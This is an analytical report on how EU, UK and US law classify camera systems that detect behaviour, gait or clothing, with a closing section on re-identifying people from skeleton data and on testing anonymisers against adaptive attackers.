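Remote biometric identification can rely on features other than the face, and Recital 15 lists gait, posture and body shape among them. Under the Commission's draft, the database can hold a single person's data. If police extract a template from a witness's video of a kidnapper and search other cameras for the same face, they are performing remote biometric identification, even if they don't know the kidnapper's name.

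Software that follows people is harder to classify. Under the 2025 guidelines, following a suspect can count as biometric identification. The 2026 draft adds that the tracking must rely on biometric data and that the system must compare this data with stored data. Under the draft, a police tool that follows a fleeing suspect across cameras by "clothing colour and body outline" falls outside the category. That example fits badly with Recital 15, because a body outline is close to a body shape. An operator that relies on the example should make sure its tracker does not compute a template of the body.

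The ban covers live identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. It also applies to a transport company that provides security under police instructions. The three exceptions are searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding suspects of certain serious crimes. Even then, police need a national law that permits the use. The Commission gives live identification of a shoplifter against a criminal database as an example of a use that remains illegal.

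All other remote biometric identification is high-risk, including a private company's live watchlist and a police search of recordings. As a rule of thumb, a search is no longer live once the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them.

A system can also fall outside the category of remote biometric identification because it is not "remote". The Commission's draft gives the example of a fenced area in a city square where a scanner compares visitors with a terrorism watchlist. If signs announce the check and visitors must stand in a marked zone and face the scanner, the Commission considers them actively involved, so the system is not remote. That is a generous reading, since anyone who wants to enter has to take part.

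### Biometric categorisation

A biometric categorisation system assigns people to categories using their biometric data. Read literally, this definition covers any action recognition system that works from skeleton data, because "falling" is a category and the joint positions are biometric data. A footnote in the 2025 guidelines supports this reading by citing an older opinion by European data protection authorities on detecting the "behaviour or specific needs of people". But the guidelines' examples are mostly lasting traits, such as age, ethnicity or a scar, so it is unclear whether a momentary action counts.

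The ban is much narrower than the definition. It covers only systems that use biometric data to work out an individual's race, political, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The Commission considers software that claims to deduce race from a voice illegal, but not software that sorts people by skin colour.

Categorisation is high-risk if it infers other sensitive or protected characteristics. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the draft by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists categorisation by health data as high-risk, but not age or gender classification for advertising. A detector that reports "person on the ground" should therefore not be high-risk, but one that reports "unsteady gait, probably ill" may be, because it infers something about health.

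The literal reading still has one practical consequence, because Article 50 requires operators of biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them, with an exception for some systems used against crime. A station operator cannot be sure that this duty doesn't apply to its fall detector, but telling people on a sign that software analyses movement would be a cheap precaution.

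### Emotion recognition

An emotion recognition system identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The word "intentions" matters for behavioural analytics because vendors market many security products as able to warn of what someone is about to do.

Under Recital 18, detecting a smile, a raised voice or a hand movement is not emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. According to the 2025 guidelines, observing that a person is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so a system that warns a tired driver is not an emotion recognition system.

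In another of the Commission's examples, which is close to urban surveillance, software performs emotion recognition when it infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is "furious and about to become violent". Calling the result an "attitude" does not change the classification, because the Commission treats an angry attitude as an emotion.

A buyer therefore has to check both the software's labels and how the operator uses them. "Arm raised" is an observation, but if the control room's manual tells staff to treat raised arms as a sign of anger, the operator is using it to infer an emotion. The vision-language model that Sethupathy and colleagues tested with the instruction "detect aggressive behaviour" is a doubtful case because its answer could describe a punch or a mood.

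The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and educational institutions, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. The Commission interprets "safety" as protecting life and health but not property. Elsewhere, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk. A bank, for example, may use emotion recognition cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, provided that it has sufficient safeguards and does not track its employees.

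A railway station is both a public place and a workplace. The Commission accepts that a system for recognising aggressive passengers will sometimes analyse security staff as well. The ban does not apply to such a system if it does not target employees, but the operator must take measures to avoid screening them and ensure that they suffer no disadvantage.

### Predicting who will commit a crime

The Act also bans systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on profiling or personality traits and characteristics", in the Commission's summary. A system may still support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban does not cover predictions of administrative offences or predictions about places, such as maps of likely burglaries.

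Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, and the 2026 draft gives behaviour, location and movements as examples. A simple classification by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because an evaluation involves some prediction or judgement.

A detector that reports a fight in progress makes no prediction. The streetlamps in Rotterdam had a riskier purpose, which was to detect suspicious behaviour before a burglary. If such a system scored a passer-by as a likely burglar only because he walked up and down the street, it would be predicting a crime from his movements without any fact linking him to one, which comes close to the banned practice. If police combined the score with evidence about an actual offence, the system would probably be high-risk instead, because the Act's high-risk list includes police tools that assess the risk of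 offending.

### Five functions, sorted

The table applies these rules to five functions that suppliers offer for city cameras.

| Function | Position under the Act | Reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a crowd | Neither banned nor high-risk | The software only detects that people are present | Inferring each person's race, which is banned |
| Detecting a fall | Normally neither | A fall is a visible movement | Inferring an illness; dispatching emergency services |
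| Flagging a fight | Neither, if the software labels punches and kicks | These are visible movements | Labelling people "angry" or "about to attack", which is high-risk |
| Flagging "nervous" movement | High-risk in public places; generally banned when aimed at staff or students | Nervousness is an emotion | Using it as the only basis for predicting a crime, which is banned |
| Finding everyone in a red coat | Neither | Clothes are not biometric data | Comparing faces or gaits with stored data |

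How the Act classifies a system can depend as much on where it is used as on what it does. The Commission's draft places people counters with thermal cameras outside the biometric categories, but a thermal camera that detects people crossing a border at an unauthorised place is high-risk under the migration rules.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritise emergency calls. A fall or fight detector that only alerts the station's own control room does neither. If it sent police patrols automatically or ranked incidents for the ambulance service, its supplier would also have to check whether it fell into this category.

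A buyer of the fight detector should read its list of labels and its instructions to operators. The label "two people exchanging blows" describes what the camera shows. "Aggression" could mean the same thing or a state of mind, and the Commission discusses the recognition of aggressive behaviour in its chapter on emotion recognition. It is therefore safer for the specification to list the movements that trigger an alert.

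Renaming the output makes less difference for the nervousness detector. A supplier could replace "nervous" with "pacing" or "looking around repeatedly", which are visible movements, but an operator who wants the alert because pacing suggests anxiety or criminal intent is still using the movement to infer an emotion or intention. The Commission's examples include "anxiousness" during an online exam.

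The draft says that software following a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket does not rely on biometric data. Police can therefore use it to find a particular person without triggering the Act's rules on identification, even though this is surveillance in the ordinary sense. The footage is still personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes more generally that a system outside the Act's bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

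Adding a human reviewer does not change any of these classifications, because they depend on the system's intended purpose. Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the high-risk list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. It never exempts a system that profiles people, so a nervousness detector that evaluates individuals would be unlikely to qualify. If several AI systems together influence a decision about a person, the Commission assesses them as one, even if they are separate modules of a product. A platform such as City Sentinel, which runs violence detection alongside facial recognition, therefore cannot count on separate treatment for the violence detector if both outputs are used in the same decision.

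### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation did not change the definition of biometric data or the list of high-risk biometric uses.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including those on live police identification and on emotion recognition at work |
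| 2 August 2026 | The duty to inform people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses discussed here (originally due on 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

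The legislators said they delayed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were not ready. The law firm COBALT points out that the transparency duties were not delayed. In December 2026, a transport company can therefore use a nervousness detector on its passengers without meeting any of the Act's high-risk requirements, but it has to inform the passengers, and data protection law applies in full.

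A high-risk system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 needs to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. The rule covers the whole model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the 2027 date can go on selling identical units later. A private shopping centre could therefore install an unchanged model in 2029 and stay outside the high-risk requirements. A buyer who wants the Act's protections should write them into the contract.

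### What critics wanted and what legislators chose

The final Act does not contain the general ban on recognising human features in public places that European data protection authorities and campaign groups demanded in 2021. Its high-risk list also has no general entry for monitoring behaviour in public. Software can therefore monitor everyone in a square for running, lying down or gathering in groups without falling into any category on the list.

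The Commission defends the short list as proportionate, saying that it covers uses with a significant risk and spares most AI systems an unnecessary burden. This argument is reasonable for a fall detector but less convincing for a network of cameras that reports many kinds of behaviour to the police, because the effect on people's freedom depends on the whole network. The Commission could close this gap by adding uses to the list, within limits set by the Act.

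The digital rights groups European Digital Rights and Access Now objected that the ban on emotion recognition covers employers and schools but leaves out the police and border authorities. In Recital 44, the legislators justify the ban by arguing that emotion recognition is unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that workers and students are in a weak position towards those who monitor them. The first argument applies just as much on a station platform. The second explains why the ban covers workplaces and schools, but a passenger whom a police officer stops because of a "nervous" walk is also in a weak position.

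European Digital Rights also opposed treating live and retrospective identification differently. The legislators considered live use more dangerous because it has immediate consequences and leaves little opportunity to check or correct a match. This is a good argument about errors but not about the loss of anonymity, since searching yesterday's recordings can reveal who attended a demonstration just as well as a live search can.

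The Act's main safeguard for retrospective police searches is authorisation by a court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. Police need it when they search for a particular suspect or convicted offender. Under the Commission's draft, they do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect, such as when they run a face from a clip against their files. The requirement is among the postponed rules, so it will not apply until December 2027.

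## Applying the law in the United Kingdom and the United States

The EU AI Act generally does not apply to camera systems in London or New York, where operators face different legal tests. Three systems show how much the tests differ: the fall detector from the station platform, a system that recognises people by their gait and keeps a template of each walk, and one that searches recordings for everyone in a red coat. European data protection law treats only the gait system as biometric identification. Britain may soon regulate all three together when the police use them, while Illinois's biometric privacy act, the strongest in the United States, covers none of them.

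### What the Home Office proposed

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 keeps the EU's definition of biometric data and the EU's purpose test, so a British police force that installs a fall detector is in roughly the same legal position as a French force under the Law Enforcement Directive.

The UK government wants to add a more specific law because police facial recognition rests on common law powers and a patchwork of statutes. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), opened to the public in December 2025, sets out this reasoning. A Croydon resident looking for the legal basis for the cameras on the high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's own policies.

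Facial recognition prompted the exercise, but the Home Office asked about three groups of technology. Biometric technologies match a person's fingerprints, DNA or face, and newer ones match their voice, irises or "the way they walk". Inferential technologies analyse a person's body and movements to infer something such as an emotion or an action. Object recognition matches things such as hats, bags and vehicles. The example given is a search through hundreds of hours of high-street footage for the route of a wanted person in a particular jacket, which is the same task as the red-coat search.

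The fall detector belongs to the inferential group because the Home Office lists "collapsed or injured" among the things such tools look for. The group also includes the polygraph, which is an odd pairing because a polygraph is supposed to reveal a hidden state of mind, while a fall is plainly visible. Unlike the British category, the EU AI Act distinguishes between the two cases.

A third example falls between them. Software monitoring live CCTV at a known suicide hotspot alerts a police station when someone repeatedly paces the area. Pacing is a visible movement, but the police want the alert because pacing may indicate suicidal intent. The EU Act would probably classify the software as emotion recognition, which includes inferring intentions.

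The Home Office said it considered the groups together because technologies with similar characteristics raise similar questions, above all about when their use can be justified, and because all of them can interfere with people's rights. But it did not treat the groups as equivalent. It asked a separate question about each, so a respondent could include one and leave out another. It also wrote that the use of "biometric and inferential technology" should always be necessary and proportionate, and did not mention object recognition in that sentence.

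The Home Office's factors for judging an interference with privacy include whether the processing serves to "locate, identify, or make inferences about people". This departs from the purpose test in data protection law, because an inference would count as an intrusion even if nobody tried to find out who the person was.

The proposal had two weaknesses concerning behaviour. It was meant to apply only to law enforcement purposes, meaning crime and threats to public security. Two of the Home Office's own examples, suicide and collapsing on a platform, fitted this scope badly because neither is a crime in England and Wales. The evidence about public opinion was also narrow. The Home Office reports that two in three people support police use of facial recognition, but its published survey questions concern searches for offenders and vulnerable people by face and barely cover software that assesses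 people's behaviour.

### How regulators and campaigners responded

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wanted all three groups included. *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) argued that inferential tools carry a significant risk of "unwarranted outcomes" for the people concerned and that the law needs to specify when and how police may use them. In a survey the ICO cited, 40% of people were uncomfortable with inferences or predictions based on their observed behaviour, and the same share were uncomfortable with predictions about their emotional state. The ICO calls this proportion high, but it is not a majority, and answers to a general question about predictions are a poor guide to what people think of a fall alarm.

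The ICO said that police who search video for objects such as clothing are processing personal information if they use the search to identify particular people or make decisions about them, and that the effect on those people can be significant. It also asked for the framework to cover public safety uses such as finding missing people, which would help with the suicide example.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, had set out its position in May 2025, before the consultation opened. According to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*, the Institute recommended a definition of biometrics that is consistent with existing law but allows categories to be added or dropped over time. It also wanted an independent regulator with the power to write codes of practice for particular uses. The Home Office cited the Institute's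 work and similarly asked whether the list of technologies should be flexible or whether Parliament should consider each new one.

Campaigners disagreed more about how to extend the rules beyond facial recognition than about whether to do so. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) argues that gait recognition engages the same rights as facial recognition and works at longer range and when the face is covered. Privacy International (2026) found the scope unclear and objected that the Home Office had not mentioned gait. The consultation does mention it, but only in the phrase about how people walk, not in its table of examples.

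The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) proposed defining the scope by function instead of technology, so that it would cover policing tools that "identify, classify, match, monitor, infer information about, and/or profile" individuals or groups. A fall detector classifies, a search for a red coat matches and a gait system identifies, so all three would be covered, and a supplier could not avoid the rules by renaming a product.

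The ICO's response contains the best argument against such breadth. Data protection law is already technology-neutral and applies to all these tools. An equally general new law might add little, and could lead to contradictory rulings if two regulators apply similar principles differently. A broad law is therefore useful only if it sets separate rules for separate tools, since it is unclear how a sensible rule for a watchlist would apply to a fall alarm.

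### What the government has decided since

The Home Office had planned to respond within 12 weeks of the consultation's close in February 2026, but took almost nine months. Its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, commits the government to a statutory framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies". The framework is to cover other public bodies as well as the police, give them specific powers and obligations, and establish an independent oversight body.

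EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the proposed rules would cover certain safeguarding work in England and Wales as well as law enforcement, which may close the gap around suicide and falls. It also reports that the consultation received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, and that the Home Office did not treat these responses as representative of public opinion.

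In the accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises a watchdog for "current and future technologies", which in extreme cases could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. Police will have a legal code of practice, and private businesses that use facial recognition against crime will have a separate one. Any technology that law enforcement uses must be independently tested for bias by age, gender or race.

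Neither the announcement nor the introduction to the government's response makes clear whether a fall detector is a "similar" technology. Even if it is, the most concrete new rule would not suit it. Police may use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be present in an area, and a fall detector is not used to find them.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics and public surveillance cameras. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked who will determine whether individual applications work and are acceptable. He also called it essential that Parliament can add other technologies later, and gave video analytics as a reason. For behaviour detection, the more pressing question is whether it works, because there may be no agreed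 way to check a label such as "suspicious", whereas a face match can be checked against a photograph.

The government plans to make the changes through the Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced when Webster made his statement on 17 November. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that members of Parliament would examine how police use new technologies and whether these deliver the intended benefits. For now, existing data protection law applies. A force that buys a behaviour detector today could reasonably ask for an independent bias test in the contract, because the government has said it will require one whatever the technology.

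### Three American ways to write the rule

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. States and cities have written their own rules, and the wording varies so much that the legal treatment of the gait system and the red-coat search can differ from place to place.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 defines a biometric identifier as "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". A company must give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting one. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, without proving harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook settled a case about its photo-tagging feature for $650 million.

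If a shopping centre in Chicago runs the gait system, the data it collects is outside this definition, because gait is not on the list. The act's second category, "biometric information", covers only information based on a listed identifier, so it also excludes a template of someone's stride, even if the template identifies the person reliably.

The red-coat search also falls outside the act, even more clearly. The act expressly excludes physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. A tool could search for all of these along with the coat and still not collect a biometric identifier. It would come under the act if it also scanned faces to sort the results.

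A plaintiff could argue that the fall detector scans face geometry because its skeleton data include the positions of the eyes, ears and nose, but the argument would probably fail. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that even a numerical representation of a face falls outside the act if it cannot identify anyone, and five points from a distant camera are much cruder than the representation in that case.

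For city cameras, the act's exclusion of state and local government leaves a larger gap than its list does. The act applies only to private entities, and it exempts contractors while they work for a government body. The Chicago police could therefore use any of the three systems, or facial recognition, without being subject to it.

California's Consumer Privacy Act defines biometric information as physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics, and its examples include "gait patterns or rhythms". The act therefore covers a gait recognition system in a Los Angeles shopping centre if the business is large enough.

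The act also has a purpose condition, whose history resembles the European dispute about the word "allow". The 2018 version covered characteristics that "can be used" to establish a person's identity. A revision that voters approved in 2020 narrowed the definition to characteristics that the business uses, or intends to use, for that purpose. A fall detector's joint positions would have been biometric information under the old wording if they were distinctive enough to identify someone, but now they qualify only if the operator also uses them, or intends to use them, to establish identity.

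A coat is not a characteristic of the body or its behaviour, so the red-coat search does not involve biometric information under California law either. Its results can still be personal information if the business could reasonably link them to a person, and the business then has duties such as telling people about the collection.

California's definition is wider than Illinois's, but its law is less strict. A business does not generally need consent before it records how someone walks. People can ask it to limit its use of sensitive information, but there are exceptions for security and physical safety, which a shopping centre would readily invoke. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches. This act, too, excludes police and other government agencies.

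City bans fill part of that gap, because most are aimed at government. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance prohibits city departments from using technology that helps to identify or verify a person "based on an individual's face". Boston's 2020 ban also covers "capturing information about an individual" from the face. It would therefore apply to software that infers anger from facial expressions, but not to software that infers it from clenched fists. Portland, Oregon, also bans facial recognition by private businesses in places open to the public.

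Neither the gait system nor the red-coat search uses a face, so both are outside the bans in San Francisco and Boston. This leaves a market for products such as Veritone Track, which lets American police search for a person and follow them through footage by attributes such as clothing and build, without facial recognition.

San Francisco's ordinance also requires city departments to get approval from the city's elected supervisors for surveillance technology in general, and it lists gait recognition software as an example. A department would therefore need approval to buy the gait system, even though the ban does not cover it. In 2024, voters weakened this safeguard for the police by allowing them to use new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

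### The plan for the New York subway

In April 2025, Michael Kemper, chief security officer of New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), told a committee of the MTA's board that the authority was studying and piloting AI to detect trouble on subway platforms. He said someone "acting out, irrational" could trigger an alert to security staff or the police, and called the idea predictive prevention.

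Kemper defended the plan with the familiar argument that too few people were watching the cameras. Staff watched only about 40% of the platform cameras in real time. An MTA spokesperson said the software would not use facial recognition and would detect behaviours, not people.

The New York Civil Liberties Union objected that AI is unreliable and biased, and that sending police to passengers in response to its alerts could make existing problems worse. This objection applies even when the software has no watchlist and identifies no one, because a wrong or badly chosen label may still lead to a dangerous encounter between an armed officer and a passenger having a mental health crisis.

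The MTA's distinction describes the technology accurately, and it would be enough to place behaviour detection outside every American definition above. Illinois's list doesn't include behaviour, California's definition requires an intention to establish identity, and the city bans apply only to faces. New York State also passed a restriction in 2024 that bars the MTA from using facial recognition and other biometric identification to enforce fare payment. It doesn't cover an alert about behaviour on a platform, because such an alert neither identifies anyone nor enforces fares.

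The same plan would be treated differently in Europe. A supplier who sold this function to a metro in the EU would have to take account of the rules on emotion recognition, because "irrational" describes a state of mind rather than a movement. In Britain, the function would clearly count as inferential technology, like the alerts that Transport for London tested at an Underground station in 2022 and 2023.

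Kemper was describing research and pilots. The MTA had not yet announced a supplier, a list of behaviours or a starting date, and its statements are not evidence that such alerts were in regular use or that they work. The list of behaviours would be the most informative document to request, since detecting a "person on the tracks" raises very different problems from detecting "irrational" behaviour.

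### What each style of drafting catches and misses

The table compares the answers for a police force (the two British rows), a large private company (Illinois and California), and a city department (San Francisco).

| Legal test | Gait recognition | Red-coat search | Fall detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law today | Strict rules for biometric identification | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules |
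| UK framework, on the widest option in the consultation | Covered as biometric | Covered as object recognition | Covered as inferential |
| Illinois | Not covered | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered |
| California | Biometric information | At most personal information | At most personal information |
| San Francisco | Not banned, but needs approval | Not banned, but probably needs approval | Not banned, but probably needs approval |

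Illinois's list of body parts is easy to apply. A company can tell in advance whether it needs consent, and a court doesn't have to investigate anyone's intentions, which helps to explain why the state could attach such strong remedies. But the list becomes outdated as new ways of identifying people appear. Because gait isn't on it, a supplier can truthfully promise to collect no "biometric identifiers" while storing data on how every visitor walks.

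California's approach works better for new ways of recognising people, because its examples do not limit the general description. But like the GDPR's purpose test, it depends on what the operator intends, which an outsider can rarely check.

A ban on facial recognition is the simplest of the three to explain and enforce, but it gives police a reason to buy other tools that achieve a similar result. A bill introduced in Congress in 2020 was meant to prevent this. It extended the definition of facial recognition to software that logs features of the "face, head, or body" to infer emotions, activities or location, which would have included many action recognition systems. The bill did not pass.

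All three American styles of law were written to control identification, so they give little protection to someone who objects to being judged by a machine in public. Only the British proposal and JUSTICE's list of functions address that objection directly. The drawback is that a fall alarm would come under the same law as a police watchlist. Whether this is excessive depends on the rules for each kind of tool, which Parliament has not yet seen.

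## Testing whether movement data identify people

On one reading of the GDPR's definition, the joint positions that a fall detector computes are biometric data if they are enough to single out one person. Researchers have trained software to tell people apart by their joint positions alone. A buyer can test how accurately such software tells people apart using data from a given system, and how much an anonymiser reduces that accuracy.

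### Why a stick figure can still identify someone

Skeleton data show body proportions, such as the length of the thigh compared with the shin, which stay the same from one minute to the next. The data also show how a person moves, such as the rhythm of their stride, their posture and how far their arms swing.

Proportions are easy to recover. Suppose the woman on the station platform stands with her hip 90 cm above the ground and her knee directly below it at 50 cm, so her thigh is 40 cm long. She takes a step, and her knee moves 24 cm forward and rises to 58 cm, which is 32 cm below the hip. The distance between the two joints is now

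$$\sqrt{24^2 + 32^2} = 40$$

The length of the thigh stays the same when the coordinates of the hip and knee change. Software can measure the distance between every pair of connected joints and average the results over many frames, which evens out some of the measurement error. This is harder with an ordinary camera because a leg that points towards the lens looks short. A depth sensor largely avoids this problem by measuring in three dimensions.

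Nobody has to program these calculations, because a neural network trained on skeletons labelled by person finds whatever distinguishes them, such as a long shin or a slight limp. *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (Moon et al., 2021) showed that widely used skeleton datasets reveal both identity and gender. Even a few points on the body can be enough to identify someone. *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che et al., 2026) cites a virtual reality study that identified 55,541 users with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movements.

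### How a leakage test works

MIRAGE is an anonymiser for skeleton data, and Carr and colleagues tested it more thoroughly than most. In their scenario, an organisation records skeleton data and sends it to an outside company for action recognition, as a station might do with a cloud service. The test measures whether the company, or anyone else who obtains the data, could also recognise people.

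The main data come from NTU RGB+D 60, a laboratory dataset recorded with Microsoft's Kinect v2 depth sensor, which gives the positions of 25 joints in three dimensions. The attacker already holds labelled recordings of 40 people, the gallery, filmed from different camera positions than the test clips. The attacker's software matches each test clip to one of the 40, and only its first choice counts. The person in the clip is always one of the 40, which makes this a closed-set test. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

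A network called SGN recognised 89.1% of actions from raw skeletons. When Carr and colleagues trained the same type of network to identify the person instead of the action, it was correct for 75.4% of clips, thirty times the rate of guessing.

SGN's designers built it for action recognition. The researchers retrained nine other action recognition networks in the same way, and the share of clips identified across all ten ranged from 48% to 77%. Two networks designed for gait recognition identified 76% and 55%, so the action networks were about as good at identifying people as the specialised ones. At this step, action recognition differs from identification in the labels used for training, so a buyer can't tell which of the two a product does from the network architecture named on its data sheet.

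### What an anonymiser changes

One way to protect people is to alter the skeletons before they leave the camera or a nearby computer. Moon and colleagues trained a network that computes a small correction for every joint in a frame and adds it to the original position. MIRAGE works in the same way, except that each correction also depends on the earlier frames, so it can respond to how someone moves as well as to a single pose. In symbols:

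$$\hat{s}_t = s_t + \beta\,\delta_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the original frame, a list of 75 numbers (three coordinates for each of 25 joints), and $\hat{s}_t$ is the frame that the outside company receives. The correction $\delta_t$ is called the residual, and the factor $\beta$ sets its strength. If a knee is 0.50 m above the ground and its residual is 0.12 m upwards, the released height is 0.62 m when $\beta$ is 1 and about 0.54 m when $\beta$ is 0.3.

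The anonymiser learns its corrections alongside several classifiers. In one step, some classifiers learn to identify people from the altered skeletons, and others learn to recognise actions from them. In the next step, the anonymiser adjusts its corrections so that the identity classifiers do worse and the action classifiers do better. Training also penalises it for moving joints too far, producing jerky motion or changing the length of bones. The two steps alternate over 30 passes through the training data, and the developers then keep only the anonymiser.

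Training against an identity classifier that examines the released skeletons made people harder to identify. In a single training run without that classifier, a later attacker identified the person in 57.9% of clips, compared with 41.9% for the full version.

MIRAGE's corrections move joints by an average of 21 cm, compared with 9 cm for the earlier anonymiser, and the largest shifts are in the legs. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not show how much of MIRAGE's advantage comes from using earlier frames and how much from moving the joints further.

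Retargeting is a more radical alternative. *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (2024) describes a network that separates the motion in a recording from the body, then replaces the body with that of a dummy skeleton. The result should show the woman's fall as if someone with different limbs had fallen.

### Frozen and adaptive attackers

Someone who knows callers only by their normal voices will struggle to recognise them when they use a voice changer. If she buys the same voice changer, she can play old recordings of the callers through it and learn how each of them sounds when distorted.

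A frozen attacker trains a model only on raw skeletons and applies it unchanged to anonymised ones. An adaptive attacker has access to the anonymiser, runs labelled recordings through it, and trains a new model on the output.

The table gives the results for SGN. Its retargeting row refers to DisentangledTMR, the method against which Carr and colleagues mainly compared their own.

| Released data | Actions recognised after retraining | Clips identified by a frozen attacker | Clips identified by an adaptive attacker |
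|---|---|---|---|
| Raw skeletons | 89.1% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Earlier frame-by-frame anonymiser | 88.7% | 44.3% | 69.4% |
| MIRAGE | 83.9% | 10.4% | 43.4% |
| Retargeting | 55.4% | 22.1% | 12.2% |
| Random guessing | about 2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A supplier who tested MIRAGE only against a frozen attacker could advertise a drop in the identification rate from 75% to 10%, but against the adaptive attacker the rate falls only to 43%. The strongest attacker, a different network called MixFormer that was trained for longer, still identified 49.3% of clips, compared with 72.8% for a MixFormer model on raw data. Carr and colleagues conclude that MIRAGE reduces identity leakage but does not anonymise the data.

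The earlier anonymiser performs much worse. It preserves almost all the information about actions, but an adaptive attacker can show that it preserves almost all the information about identity too.

In the retargeting row, the frozen attacker does better than the adaptive one, so a tester should run both and report the higher figure.

The adaptive attacker is the right model for misuse by insiders, which is what people mostly fear when they worry about a system's purpose quietly changing. The attack requires labelled recordings of the people concerned and access to the anonymiser. A camera operator has the anonymiser and can film its own staff, and a supplier that ships the same anonymiser to many customers can hardly keep it secret. The model is less realistic for someone who only steals a file of skeletons, since that person may have neither the recordings nor the anonymiser.

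The results also show that action and identity information overlap only partly. MIRAGE lowers identification by 32 percentage points and action recognition by about five. Retargeting removes more identity information, but it reduces action recognition by over a third. It also needs the complete clip before it can start, which would delay an alarm.

The five-point loss assumes that the recipient trains a new action model. An existing model, trained on raw skeletons, recognised only 37% of actions in MIRAGE's output. In a single run, lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 raised this to about 78%, but an adaptive attacker then identified the person in 60% of clips. A station that wants to keep its current fall detector would therefore have to accept either frequent failures or weak anonymisation.

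Average identification rates hide large differences between people. With one of the frozen attackers, the rate for the median person was 1.6%, below chance, while the most exposed person was identifiable in 43.9% of clips. The same two people were the most exposed for seven of the twelve networks tested. Someone with an unusual build or walk may get much less protection than the average suggests.

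### How rarely researchers test adaptive attackers

In *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition*, Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2026, selected from 885 records. They counted 20 papers that tested only or mainly naive attackers, who take no account of the anonymisation, and three that tested adaptive attackers. The review's counts are not always consistent (its paper-by-paper table has 28 entries), but adaptive testing is rare in all of them.

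Fewer than 15% of the papers tested whether a method still works on a different dataset, and only about 40% came with code. No two papers used the same evaluation protocol, so a buyer cannot rank products by comparing the percentages reported in their supporting research.

The review by Ul Amin and colleagues shows how weak tests can mislead. It ranks skeleton methods among the best compromises between privacy and usefulness, and credits Moon and colleagues with keeping 90 to 95% of action accuracy while anonymising gender and identity. When Carr and colleagues trained that anonymiser under their own protocol and attacked it adaptively, identification fell by only six points. Ul Amin and colleagues do warn that switching to skeletons does not guarantee privacy unless someone has tried to re-identify the people in them. Their ranking would probably be different if more of the papers they reviewed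 had run that test.

### From 40 people in a laboratory to a street

A closed-set test on 40 people can prove that skeleton data carry information about identity, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely software is to recognise a stranger in a city square.

Gallery size matters, though less than one might expect. Carr and colleagues repeated their test on two larger datasets, training MIRAGE from scratch on each.

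| Dataset | People | Guessing | Identified, raw skeletons | Identified after MIRAGE, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU RGB+D 60 | 40 | 2.5% | 75.4% | 43.4% |
| NTU RGB+D 120 | 106 | 0.9% | 67.6% | 36.5% |
| ETRI-Activity3D | 100 | 1.0% | 45.6% | 17.8% |

After MIRAGE, the attacker's success rate was lower with 106 people than with 40, but it was about 39 times the rate of guessing, compared with 17 times for 40 people. The results in the bottom two rows differ greatly even though the number of people is nearly the same, which suggests that recording conditions and the choice of actions matter at least as much as the number of people.

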